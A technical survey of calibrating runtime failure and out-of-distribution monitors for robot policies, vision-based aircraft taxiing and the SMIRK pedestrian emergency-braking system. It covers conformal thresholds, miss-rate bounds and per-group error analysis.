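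where e_t is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. A failure lowers δ_t, which widens the next range, while a success raises it slightly. Over a long period the share of failures approaches δ, whatever the inputs. If δ_t starts at 0.1 and γ is 0.01, the share is certain to be within about one percentage point of the target after 10,000 steps. But this is a share of all steps. If only 1% of steps are unsafe, a monitor could miss every one of them and still meet a 10% target.

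For streams with no labels, Balachandran proposes setting the threshold on the incoming data, of which an unknown share π is unfamiliar. The method estimates an upper limit for π and sets the threshold so that at most a share α(1 − π) of all inputs raise alarms, where α is the target false alarm rate. Even if every alarm were false, the alarms would cover at most α(1 − π)/(1 − π) = α of the familiar inputs. For example, with a target of 10% and 5% unfamiliar inputs, the monitor may raise 95 alarms per 1,000 inputs. If all 95 fell on the 950 familiar inputs, the false alarm rate would be exactly 10%.

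This kept the false alarm rate below 10% in all 1,695 test runs with substantial drift, with an average of 4.2%. However, the method missed more unfamiliar inputs, typically catching about two thirds of those that a threshold set with labels would have caught. Some such loss is unavoidable. When unusual inputs become more common, familiar inputs may have become more varied, or unfamiliar inputs that resemble the most unusual familiar ones may have arrived. Without labels, the two cases can look identical. Balachandran proves that if unfamiliar inputs make up 5% of the stream in the second case, a method that holds false alarms to 10% in the first can, in the worst case, catch at most 69% of them. The method also needs an assumed maximum for π. The operator can set this in advance or estimate it from the stream, but the estimate is valid only if the drift in familiar inputs outweighs the effect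 of unfamiliar inputs that score as ordinary.

Adapting more than a detector's threshold can make it worse at recognizing unfamiliar inputs. Some detectors store the inputs that they classify as unfamiliar and compare later inputs with this store. If a detector adds a fixed share of every batch, it stores the most unusual familiar inputs whenever a batch contains no unfamiliar ones. It may then classify similar familiar inputs as unfamiliar and store them too. In Balachandran's tests, when unfamiliar inputs were few and came in bursts, familiar inputs eventually made up over 90% of the store, and the detector's AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. Judging new entries only against a fixed reserve of familiar examples stopped the decline, but the detector still ranked inputs no better than one that had never adapted.

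## Robot policies with failure detectors calibrated on successful runs

A robot that folds a rope or stacks blocks makes dozens of decisions in a single attempt. A strange camera image may do no harm, and a series of small errors can ruin an attempt even when every image looks ordinary. Researchers therefore judge whole attempts, called runs, rather than single images as they would for an image classifier. A run counts as unsafe if the robot is going to fail its task, so the false alarm rate is the share of successful runs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of failed runs that it does not flag.

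Developers can easily record successful runs, but failed ones are harder to collect because a failing robot may break things or hurt people, and nobody can list all the ways it might fail. Most of the detectors below therefore use only successful runs. Conformal calibration uses those runs to set an upper limit on the false alarm rate, but setting one on the miss rate requires examples of failure.

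### How the robot plans

The robot's policy is a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. It learns by imitation, for example from 200 recorded demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block into place. Many such policies are diffusion models, which start from random numbers and refine them into a plan, so the same scene can lead to different plans. A typical policy plans 16 movements, the robot carries out the first eight, and the policy then plans again from new images.

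If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the randomness lets the policy reproduce both. Two very different plans for the same scene therefore don't by themselves indicate a problem, so a monitor needs a subtler score than the spread of the plans.

### STAC: comparing successive plans

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a score called STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency). When a policy plans 16 movements and carries out eight before replanning, the last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. If the robot is doing well, the two should agree.

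Comparing one old plan with one new plan would not work, because they may differ by chance. STAC instead draws a whole batch of plans at each planning step, for example 256, and compares the batches over the shared moments. One suitable measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance² = (average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

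The similarity of two plans is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different. Suppose that half of the plans in each batch pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. The average similarity is then about 0.5 within the old batch, within the new batch and between the two, so the distance is about zero. If every old plan goes left and every new one goes right, the squared distance is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. STAC adds up the distances over the run so far and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

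Ordinary decisions can raise the score too. If half of the old plans go left and half go right, and the robot then commits to going left, the squared distance is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, although nothing is wrong. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to STAC in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. These increases also occur in successful runs, so they raise the threshold and make real failures harder to detect.

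### FIPER: requiring two warning signs

Römer and colleagues propose FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its plans are uncertain at the same time. Either sign alone can be harmless. For example, the plans may be briefly uncertain even in a successful run.

FIPER uses two extra networks to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. One has random weights that never change. The other learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. It does this well for observations like those it trained on and badly for others, so the distance between the two outputs is the unfamiliarity score. Both networks receive the features that the policy extracts from the camera images. These features leave out many visual details that don't affect the robot's movements.

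For the uncertainty of the plans, FIPER divides the space around the robot's hand into small cells. It draws a batch of plans and counts, for each planned moment, what share p of the plans puts the hand in each cell. The entropy for that moment is

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

and FIPER adds up the entropies over all the planned moments. With 32 plans, the entropy at one moment is 0 if all of them put the hand in the same cell, 1 if they divide equally between two cells, and 5 if each has a cell of its own. Two clear options thus score low however far apart they are, whereas the variance of the plans would be high.

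FIPER sums both scores over a sliding window of recent steps, so a single odd step does not trigger an alarm. Each sum has its own threshold.

### From successful runs to a threshold

Conformal calibration works with either score. Let δ be the highest false alarm rate that the designer accepts.

1. Record N successful runs that played no part in training the policy or the detector.
2. For each run, keep the highest score that it reached at any step. For STAC this is the final total, because a sum of distances never falls.
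3. Sort these N values from lowest to highest.
4. Use the value at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 50 runs and a δ of 5%, the rank is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, rounded up to 49. The monitor raises an alarm when a new run's score exceeds the 49th smallest of the 50 values.

The proof assumes only that the 50 old runs and the new successful run are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 51 runs is equally probable. This holds when the runs are independent and come from the same conditions. The new run's highest score is then equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it lands in one of the two places above the 49th-lowest old score, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/51, or 3.9%. The argument does not depend on how the scores are distributed or how well they indicate failure.

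The extra 1 in the formula represents the new run. A designer who left it out would take 95% of 50, round up to the 48th value, and get an average false alarm rate of 3/51, or 5.9%. For small samples, the formula may give a rank higher than the number of runs. With ten runs and a δ of 5%, the rank is 11, so no threshold taken from the data can give the guarantee. Even the highest of the ten values gives an average false alarm rate of 1/11, or 9.1%.

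The same limit holds for FIPER's pair of thresholds. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores cross their thresholds, so it cannot raise false alarms on more runs than either score would alone. If one score were enough, the two false alarm rates could add up, and the limit would be 2δ.

### An average over monitors

The 3.9% figure is an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the designer might have recorded. But the designer records only one set and uses the threshold from it for months. If those 50 runs happen to have unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low and the false alarm rate will be too high that whole time.

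How far off can it be? Let p be the true false alarm rate of one particular monitor. It exceeds some value x only if at most one of the 50 calibration runs came from the top fraction x of all successful runs, because otherwise the 49th value would lie inside that top fraction. The probability of this is

P(p > x) = (1 − x)^50 + 50x(1 − x)^49

This is the upper tail of a Beta(2, 49) distribution, whose mean is again 2/51. At x = 5% the formula gives 0.28, so more than a quarter of designers who follow the procedure exactly will get a monitor whose false-alarm rate exceeds the target. The 95th percentile of that rate is about 9%, falling to about 6.2% with 1,000 calibration runs.

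A designer who wants 95% confidence that a particular monitor's false alarm rate is at most 5% can set the threshold at the highest score from 59 successful runs. The chance that the rate exceeds 5% is then 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The same reasoning gives the binomial limit for a test with no missed detections.

### Why each run counts once

Calibrating on the highest score of each run solves two problems with calibrating on every step's score, such as all 2,000 scores from fifty runs of 40 steps. First, successive steps of a run resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable with the steps of a new run, whereas the runs themselves can still be independent. Second, a limit on false alarms per step is not a limit per run.

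Römer and colleagues tested what happens otherwise by setting thresholds for ten values of δ between 1% and 10% (5.5% on average) and averaging the results over five tasks.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | False alarms | Failed runs detected | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Highest score of each run | 13% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Both scores | Band around the average run | 16% | 72% | 0.47 |
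| Both scores | Separate value for each step | 35% | 91% | 0.30 |
| Either score | Highest score of each run | 57% | 93% | 0.20 |

Detection time is given as a share of the longest permitted run. The band follows the average score of successful runs over time and adds a margin wide enough to cover whole runs, so the conformal limit applies to it too. The limit does not apply to the separate values, which are set without accounting for the repeated chances of a false alarm during a run. Römer and colleagues still prefer the separate values for FIPER because these detect far more failures and do so sooner.

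With that choice, FIPER would raise about 19 false alarms for every true one if these rates hold in ordinary use and the robot fails in one run out of 50.

### Why false alarms exceeded the target

Even the thresholds with a conformal guarantee produced false alarms on 13% and 16% of successful runs, against an average target of 5.5%. Römer and colleagues explain that the guarantee covers only runs under the same conditions as the calibration runs, whereas their test included scenes they had deliberately altered, for example by changing the size of blocks or twisting the rope. In the two simulated tasks, sorting and stacking blocks, nearly two thirds of the successful test runs took place in altered scenes.

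Römer and colleagues also trained FIPER's novelty score on the same runs that set its threshold, so new successful runs look more unusual than they are. The same problem affects image detectors whose thresholds come from training data. Römer and colleagues suggest that using separate calibration runs, and more of them, could bring the false alarm rate closer to the target. The two real robots had only ten calibration runs each, too few for a target below 9.1%.

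Agia's results show the effect of altered scenes more clearly because they separate the two kinds of run. In one simulated task, a two-armed robot had to close a box with three lids. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with boxes of familiar proportions and in 41% with altered ones. Agia calibrated every score on 50 successful runs with familiar boxes, for a target of 5%.

| Score | False alarms, familiar boxes | False alarms, altered boxes | Failures detected, altered boxes |
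|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 6% | 7% | 99% |
| Difference from the closest new plan | 3% | 73% | 100% |
| Unfamiliarity of the observation | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread of the plans | 6% | 0% | 28% |

All four rates are as close to 5% as can be expected from a single set of 50 runs with familiar boxes, but they range from 0% to 100% with altered boxes. Calibration could not have revealed this because it used no altered boxes. The unfamiliarity score raised an alarm on every altered box, including those the robot closed successfully. STAC did well because the robot's plans stayed consistent whenever it was handling the box well.

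A very small calibration set can cause large errors even when the scene doesn't change. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. A technician controlled the robot remotely, so the test did not involve a learned policy. The monitor uses a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras and joint sensors will record next, and its score is the uncertainty of that prediction.

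Ward and colleagues calibrated the threshold on seven successful runs and tested it on seven others, aiming for a false alarm rate of 15%. Over 32 random divisions of the runs, the rate averaged 12.1%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. With only seven test runs, each false alarm adds 14 percentage points to the rate. A random score, included for comparison, produced 45% false alarms. Conformal calibration should hold even a random score to 15% on average, so the test probably did not meet all the conditions of the proof. Ward and colleagues suspect that the calibration runs sometimes differed from the test runs, which can easily happen in such a small collection.

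### What the guarantee leaves open

The calibration uses only successful runs, so it cannot limit the miss rate. For example, if a monitor ignored the robot and drew one random number per run, conformal calibration would still hold its false alarm rate to 5% on average, but the monitor would miss about 95% of failures.

Real scores can come close to this. In another of Agia's simulated tasks, two arms had to cover an object with a cloth. When the object lay in an unfamiliar place, the robot tended to release the cloth too early while moving smoothly and consistently. STAC raised false alarms on 7% of successful runs but detected only 12% of failures.

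The miss rate can also change while the false alarm rate stays low. For the task with the T-shaped block, Agia varied how many movements the robot carried out before planning again. STAC detected 95% of failures with eight movements but only 61% with two, because the old and new plans were then so close in time that they agreed even when the robot was failing. The false alarm rate was below 5% throughout, so checking only false alarms would not have revealed the drop in detection.

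To catch smooth failures, Agia adds a second monitor, a vision-language model that checks from video whether the robot is making progress. Either monitor can raise the alarm. On the cloth task, adding the second monitor increased the share of failures detected from 12% to 88% and the false alarm rate from 7% to 11%. The conformal limit covers only STAC, so the combined false alarm rate has no guarantee. On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, the two monitors together detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. These tests used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better.

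A test with few failures also gives an imprecise estimate of the miss rate. The world-model score of Ward and colleagues detected 95.1% of failures on average, but the test included only nine failed runs. By the binomial limit, even a monitor that caught all nine could have a true miss rate as high as 28%.

### Detection delay

An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time for the fallback. The detection delay is the time between the start of a failure and the alarm. If a robot begins to lose its grip on a glass one second before dropping it, and needs 0.3 seconds to react to an alarm, the detection delay can be at most 0.7 seconds.

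The robot studies count an alarm at any point in a failed run as a detection, however late, and time it from the start of the run, because nobody has marked when each failure began. With the altered boxes, in runs that could last 24 seconds, STAC raised its alarms after 14.7 seconds on average and the vision-language model after 21.0 seconds. These averages do not show whether the alarms came early enough, because that depends on when the robot hit the box or bent a lid. Agia describes the method as detecting failures as they occur, not predicting them.

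The average also leaves out missed failures, so a detector that catches only the obvious early ones can appear fast. So can one that raises an alarm at the start of nearly every run. To discourage both, Römer and colleagues give each detected failure a credit of 1 − t/T, where t is the time of the alarm and T is the maximum length of a run. A missed failure gets no credit. The score is the mean of two numbers, the average credit across all failed runs and the share of successful runs with no alarm. A monitor that always raises an alarm immediately scores 0.5, as does one that never raises an alarm. FIPER scored 0.65 and STAC 0.57.

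How a monitor combines scores over time also affects the delay. Römer and colleagues found that judging each step separately gave slightly earlier alarms but flagged most successful runs. Adding up scores from the start of the run, as STAC does, could improve accuracy but gave much later alarms. They concluded that such totals identify failures mostly because failed runs last longer and so accumulate higher scores. This may explain why the two studies disagree about STAC. Römer and colleagues summed STAC's distances over only 15 steps, and STAC detected 49% of failures on recorded runs with the T-shaped block from Agia's experiments.

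Averaged over all five tasks, STAC detected 52% of failures with 17% false alarms, while FIPER detected 92% with 35% false alarms. Part of that difference comes from FIPER's more sensitive threshold. With the band threshold, FIPER produced 16% false alarms and detected 72% of failures, still more than STAC, but its alarms came later, at 0.47 of the maximum run length against 0.42. Römer and colleagues chose the window and threshold type for each method based on its results on the test runs. A developer with no recorded failures could not do this, so all of these figures are probably somewhat optimistic for a new robot.

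### Limiting misses with recorded faults

A designer who does have examples of failure can reverse the ranking argument. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) does this for machines that estimate their position from camera images. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the first step of the plan. The paper's version always keeps a second plan ready that reaches a safe state without the camera. For instance, a drone that has to cross a busy road slows down until it can definitely land on one side or the other.

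The designer decides how large an error in the estimated position the controller can tolerate. Any larger error is a fault, and the monitor has to raise an alarm by the first step at which one occurs. For calibration, the designer records runs and, in each run that contains a fault, notes the monitor's score at the first faulty step. As before, each run supplies at most one value, which avoids the problem of similar neighbouring steps.

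Suppose the calibration runs contain 49 faults, and the monitor raises an alarm when its score reaches or exceeds the second-lowest of the 49 fault scores. A new fault from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of 50 places in the ranking, and the monitor can miss it only if it takes one of the lowest two. The miss rate is therefore at most 2/50, or 4%, again as an average over calibration sets. However, this threshold does not limit the false alarm rate. If the score separates faults poorly from normal operation, the threshold will be so low that it produces constant alarms.

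The general bound of Sinha and colleagues is

miss rate ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

where δ is the designer's setting, n is the number of faults in the calibration data, and TV is the total variation distance between faults in calibration and faults in service. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two conditions give to the same event. If 30% of faults in calibration have a score below some value, and 40% of those in service do, TV is at least 0.1. A miss limit of 5% then becomes 15% or more. The designer cannot calculate TV from the calibration data, because it depends on conditions that have not occurred yet. Sinha and colleagues note that no tight limit on it is possible without further assumptions.

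TV is zero if the environment stays the same and the machine already uses the new controller during calibration, with a supervisor that receives the true position and triggers the fallback at the first fault. The designer therefore needs accurate position measurements for every calibration run. A limit of 5% also requires at least 20 recorded faults. If a fault occurs in one run out of 1,000, that means about 20,000 runs, unless the designer can provoke faults deliberately.

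A guarantee for the whole machine also requires that the remaining sensors are accurate, that disturbances such as wind stay within known limits, and that the machine starts from a position where a safe fallback exists. If all these conditions hold, the limit on missed faults is also a limit on the chance that the machine leaves its safe region.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to steer along a runway. They trained its vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then added rain, snow and darkness to the simulation. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others from the same mix of conditions. The measured miss rate stayed within the limit at every setting. The monitor's score was an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the camera image. This score separated faults well from normal operation, so false alarms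 were close to zero even with a miss limit of 5%.

With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs in which it braked to a stop, it would have failed otherwise. The other stops were unnecessary, even when the vision error was real, and the aircraft could not recover from them because the method does not allow a return to normal operation after an alarm.

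## A pedestrian braking system that ignores unfamiliar objects

When the monitor on the simulated aircraft raises a false alarm, the aircraft brakes for no reason. In SMIRK, an experimental emergency brake for cars, a false alarm instead keeps the car from braking for a person. SMIRK brakes when the car is about to hit a pedestrian, but its monitor cancels the braking if the supposed pedestrian looks too different from those in the training images, which leaves the driver to react alone.

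In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present the braking system SMIRK and a safety case for it, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK runs in a driving simulator, and the safety case covers only its learned part. RISE, the Swedish research institute that publishes the software, rules out any use in real vehicles. The setting is deliberately easy, with a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line.

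### How an alarm cancels the brake

SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps.

1. A radar tracks objects ahead and calculates when the car will hit them if neither changes speed or direction.
2. If that moment is less than four seconds away, a neural network called YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image and draws a box around any it finds.
3. An autoencoder tries to rebuild the contents of the box. If the reconstruction error is too large, the monitor raises an alarm and the car does not brake.
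4. A few hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

The third step is a monitor that protects against objects YOLOv5 mistakes for people, such as traffic cones. For this monitor, a wrong detection counts as unsafe and a correct detection counts as safe.

| | The detector found a real pedestrian | The detector mistook another object for one |
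|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | False alarm: the car does not brake for a person | True alarm: the car rightly drives on |
| **No alarm** | The car rightly brakes | Miss: the car brakes for nothing |

Like SMIRK, the simulated car in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* used YOLOv5. Its false alarms stopped the car and reduced driving time, whereas SMIRK's false alarms reduced protection for pedestrians.

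At first, the autoencoder received the whole camera image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a single object on the road hardly affected the reconstruction error. Borg and colleagues then tried three ways of cutting out the detected object. The best one stretched the contents of the bounding box to the average proportions of a pedestrian in the training images.

### Two hazards and their limits

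The project's partners identified two hazards. The first is that the system misses a pedestrian, who may well die, although the driver can still prevent the accident by braking. The second is ghost braking, where the system makes an emergency stop for something that is not a pedestrian. This can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

This difference is the best argument for letting an alarm cancel the brake. Suppose that failing to brake for a pedestrian is ten times as harmful as ghost braking. If the monitor's probabilities are calibrated, it should cancel only when it is at least 10/(10 + 1), or 91%, sure that the detection is wrong. Now suppose that the driver brakes in time in 19 cases out of 20. The expected harm of a missed pedestrian drops to half that of ghost braking, and the threshold drops to 0.5/1.5, or 33%. The right setting depends heavily on how often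 drivers react in time, which the simulator tests did not measure. In a driverless car, there would be no fallback if the monitor wrongly cancelled the brake.

Borg and colleagues set three main limits on missed pedestrians. SMIRK must detect the pedestrian in at least 93% of images within 80 m, and miss one in at most 7% of images within 50 m. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must miss the pedestrian at most once. For ghost braking, they allow false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m. They use a share of all images because correct negatives can't be counted, since every patch of empty road would be one.

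The 7% and the 0.1% follow earlier research on monitors for neural networks and do not come from a tolerable hazard rate. Converting them into accidents per hour would require knowing how often the radar reports an imminent collision and with what kinds of object.

### How the researchers chose the threshold

YOLOv5 has its own confidence threshold, above which it reports a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues set it to 0.448, which gave false detections in 0.1% of 27,843 validation images.

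The autoencoder's threshold was a reconstruction error of 0.004. At roughly this value, the number of rejected images equalled the number of outliers in the validation set, which were pictures of a cylinder. Let k be the number of cylinder images, m the number of these that the monitor wrongly accepts, and f the number of pedestrian images that it wrongly rejects. The monitor rejects k − m + f images. Setting this equal to k gives f = m, so choosing the threshold this way makes the two errors equal in number.

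Equal numbers of missed cylinders and false alarms can mean very unequal error rates. Cylinders appeared in about 0.23% of the development images, which suggests about 64 in the validation set. If the monitor accepted ten of those and rejected ten pedestrians, it would miss 16% of the cylinders but raise false alarms on less than 0.04% of the pedestrians. With more cylinders in the validation set, the same rule would have set a lower threshold and rejected more images. The threshold of 0.004 therefore depends on how many cylinders the researchers included, not on which error does more harm or how common such objects are on a road.

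The autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range, probably because few training images showed pedestrians that close. It did well when the researchers ignored everything closer than 30 m, but that setting would leave many objects unchecked. After comparing limits of 10, 20 and 30 m, they switched the monitor off below 10 m. Within 10 m, the car brakes for anything the detector classifies as a pedestrian, unless the monitor rejected it earlier.

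SMIRK follows the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so an object that the monitor has rejected stays rejected. This helps against ghost braking. At ten images a second, a cone could appear in 40 images during the last four seconds. Without the policy, if the monitor had an independent 1% chance of accepting the cone in each image, the car would brake for it with a probability of 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%. With the policy, a cone that the monitor rejects in the first image can't trigger braking later. But if the monitor wrongly rejects a pedestrian once, the policy prevents it from correcting the false alarm a tenth of a second later, and the driver has to deal with the rest of the encounter.

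### Results on the verification data

The simulator offered eight human figures and five simple shapes, and the researchers used each in only one dataset. They developed the system with two men, a woman and the cylinder. Their internal test used another man and woman, a sphere and a cone. The verification data contained a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. Engineers who had not helped develop the network ran the verification.

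| | Detector alone | With autoencoder | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m | 330 (0.21% of images) | 23 (0.015%) | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 210 | 2,972 | none set |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 165 (0.18% of images) | 2,927 (3.2%) | 7% |
| Correct detections within 80 m | 96.1% of images | 94.4% | at least 93% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1% as written, 3% as tested |

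SMIRK would have exceeded its limit on false detections without the autoencoder, but met every limit that Borg and colleagues applied once it was included. However, they tested the sequences against a 3% limit, and their written requirement allows only 1%. All 2,762 additional misses were within 50 m. One table gives 2,972 for that range, but the other tables give 2,927, which matches the sum of 165 and 2,762.

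The autoencoder removed 307 false detections and added nine times as many missed pedestrians. This ratio depends on the mix of images, because pedestrians outnumbered shapes by more than 200 to 1. Subtracting the pedestrian images from the totals leaves 708 images of shapes within 80 m, with 306 false detections, all of which the autoencoder removed. It also rejected about 1.8% of correctly detected pedestrians. At these rates, in a test with 1,000 images of each kind, it would prevent about 430 false detections and add about 18 misses. Whether the autoencoder is worth using depends on how often cars meet pedestrians and how often they meet objects that resemble them, and the safety case gives no figure for either.

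### The construction worker

The extra misses were spread very unevenly across the three figures. The paper reports results for men, women and children, and the data split shows that each group contains one figure.

| Figure | Missed, detector alone | Missed, with autoencoder | Added | Share of images within 50 m missed, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 | about 8.5% |
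| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 | 13 | about 0.3% |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 | 0.8% |

The counts cover all distances, and most misses of the child occurred at more than 80 m, outside the range SMIRK has to cover. The last column is based on the assumption that the three figures appear in about equally many images within 50 m, as they do in the whole dataset.

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses. The worker's miss rate is about 8.5%, above the 7% limit, while the average for all three figures is 3.2%. The system missed the worker far more often than the child at the distances where braking matters, although the child caused the most errors overall. Borg and colleagues call the children the most troublesome group and check only that group separately against the limits.

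The worker's clothing is a more plausible cause than his sex. The autoencoder had learned to rebuild only three figures in casual or business dress, and in the internal test the monitor added similar numbers of misses for the man (ten) and the woman (eleven). But the data include only one worker, so researchers can't separate the effect of clothing from that of the figure's other features. The images are public in AI Sweden's *smirk and moresmirk datasets*, so other researchers could examine which ones the monitor rejects.

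An average miss rate weights each group's miss rate by its share of the test. With three equal groups, SMIRK could miss one group in a fifth of that group's images and still pass a 7% limit, provided it nearly always detected the other two. The average also changes with the mix of people. If construction workers made up 5% of pedestrians and the other two figures shared the rest equally, the average would be about 0.9%. At roadworks where 90% of pedestrians were workers, it would be about 7.7%, even though the miss rate for workers would be the same.

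The developers' own test did not reveal the problem, since the autoencoder raised the miss rate within 50 m only from 0.28% to 0.31%. The rate in verification was ten times as high because one of three new pedestrian figures happened to look unfamiliar. Three other figures might have produced a much lower or higher rate, and using 200,000 images of the same three does not reduce that uncertainty.

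Differences between other groups are smaller. The monitor rejected about 2.1% of correct detections of running pedestrians and 1.1% of walking ones. Within 50 m, the detector itself apparently missed only people who were cut off by the edge of the image. Only 61 of the 2,762 misses that the autoencoder added were of people cut off this way, so it mostly rejected people who were fully in the picture.

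### From image errors to collisions

An error in one image need not lead to an accident. A detection counts as correct only if the detector's box and the true box overlap on at least half of the total area they cover. A box around only the upper half of a child's body may therefore count as a false detection, even though braking would be right. All 23 false detections that remained within 80 m were harmless in this way.

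The danger may also be smaller than the additional misses suggest. A car approaching a standing pedestrian at more than 45 km/h is over 50 m away four seconds before a collision. The autoencoder added no misses between 50 and 80 m, so the car should be braking before it reaches the range where false alarms occur. The false alarms matter mainly when the car is slow or the pedestrian steps out late, which leaves the driver little time as well.

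Borg and colleagues tested the complete system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. The car began to brake at the first possible moment in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. Neither the detector nor the monitor made an error in the two collisions. In one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away while the car was travelling at 16 m/s, and braking hardly reduced its speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 m away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 m/s before the impact.

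The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 encounters, and the car braked each time. It also braked when the researchers repeated those four encounters with slightly different speeds and distances. This is weak evidence that the worker is safe, because the car would brake in all eight encounters about half the time even if each had an independent 8.5% chance of a false alarm.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same distinction to a different monitor. In a use case with a stopped car ahead, the researchers assess whether their monitor intervenes only for perception errors that create a hazard.

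### What thirteen tests without ghost braking show

In 13 further scenarios, a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid was on a collision course with the car, and SMIRK never braked, as intended. If these were random draws from the objects that cars meet, the 95% binomial upper limit on the rate of false braking would be 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%. Even if SMIRK braked for one such object in 20, it would have about an even chance of passing all 13 tests. It also passed 13 more tests, but these were the same scenarios with small changes.

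The researchers also chose the scenarios to cover combinations of distance, speed and shape rather than drawing them at random, so even the 21% limit does not apply to real roads. The 306 false detections that the autoencoder removed are weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from at most 40 recorded crossings by two shapes.

Real roads contain animals, rubbish bags and road signs, some of which look much more like people than a pyramid does. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator contains only what they add to it, which limits the value of the tests with non-pedestrian objects. They also gave every shape the same simple radar signature, and say that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

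The opposite problem arises when a real person looks unusual. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, not people sitting or lying on the road. An alarm on such a person would correctly flag the image as unfamiliar, but it would also cancel braking when it is needed.

### Later work on the monitor

Henriksson, who designed SMIRK's monitor, presents it in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023) as part of a series of studies that moved from small images to photographs of real streets. Methods that worked on small images did not always transfer to realistic driving tasks and often needed considerable tuning. Developers have to repeat any tuning for every new version of the network, so they can't simply keep a threshold like 0.004 after an update.

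A follow-up study used networks that assign a class, such as road or car, to every pixel of a street scene. The monitor computed a Mahalanobis distance for each pixel and rejected pixels whose distance exceeded a threshold. In one example from the training images, rejecting about a quarter of the pixels cut the error measure from 0.12 to 0.06. Henriksson found this tradeoff between keeping pixels and reducing error in all four driving datasets, and expects that rejecting outliers will always lose some valid inputs too. In some experiments, rejecting pixels increased the error on the remaining pixels.

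The thesis also describes an alternative to discarding rejected detections, which is to pass them to further networks. This improved performance in a study of partly hidden pedestrians. A braking system built this way could check a rejected pedestrian detection again before leaving the decision to the driver, although the second network would need to be tested separately on people such as the construction worker.

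## An aircraft taxiing system that aborts when its vision is doubtful

Once SMIRK's monitor has rejected an object, the system never checks that object again. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) study a monitor that does allow repeated checks. It checks the camera images used by TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. When the monitor, which they call a run-time guard, rejects an image, the system takes another one and aborts only after several rejections in a row. They tested the guard on recorded images and in a mathematical model of the aircraft.

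TaxiNet estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it points away from the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft fails if it is more than 8 metres from the centre line, which takes it off the taxiway, or turns more than 35 degrees away from the line, which makes it hard to manoeuvre. For the guard, a wrong estimate counts as unsafe and a rejected image counts as an alarm.

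### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a small table of probabilities, because nobody can write down an exact model of a camera in every kind of weather and the network is too large for most methods of proof. They divide the aircraft's position into five classes (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and its heading into three, then run TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and count how often it assigns each class. The result is a confusion matrix, shown here for the heading.

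| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network estimates "straight" with a probability of 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, "left" with 0.304 and "right" with 0.021. The same calculation on the position matrix shows that when the aircraft is on the centre line, the network estimates "centre" with a probability of 0.842, "left" with 0.010 and "right" with 0.148.

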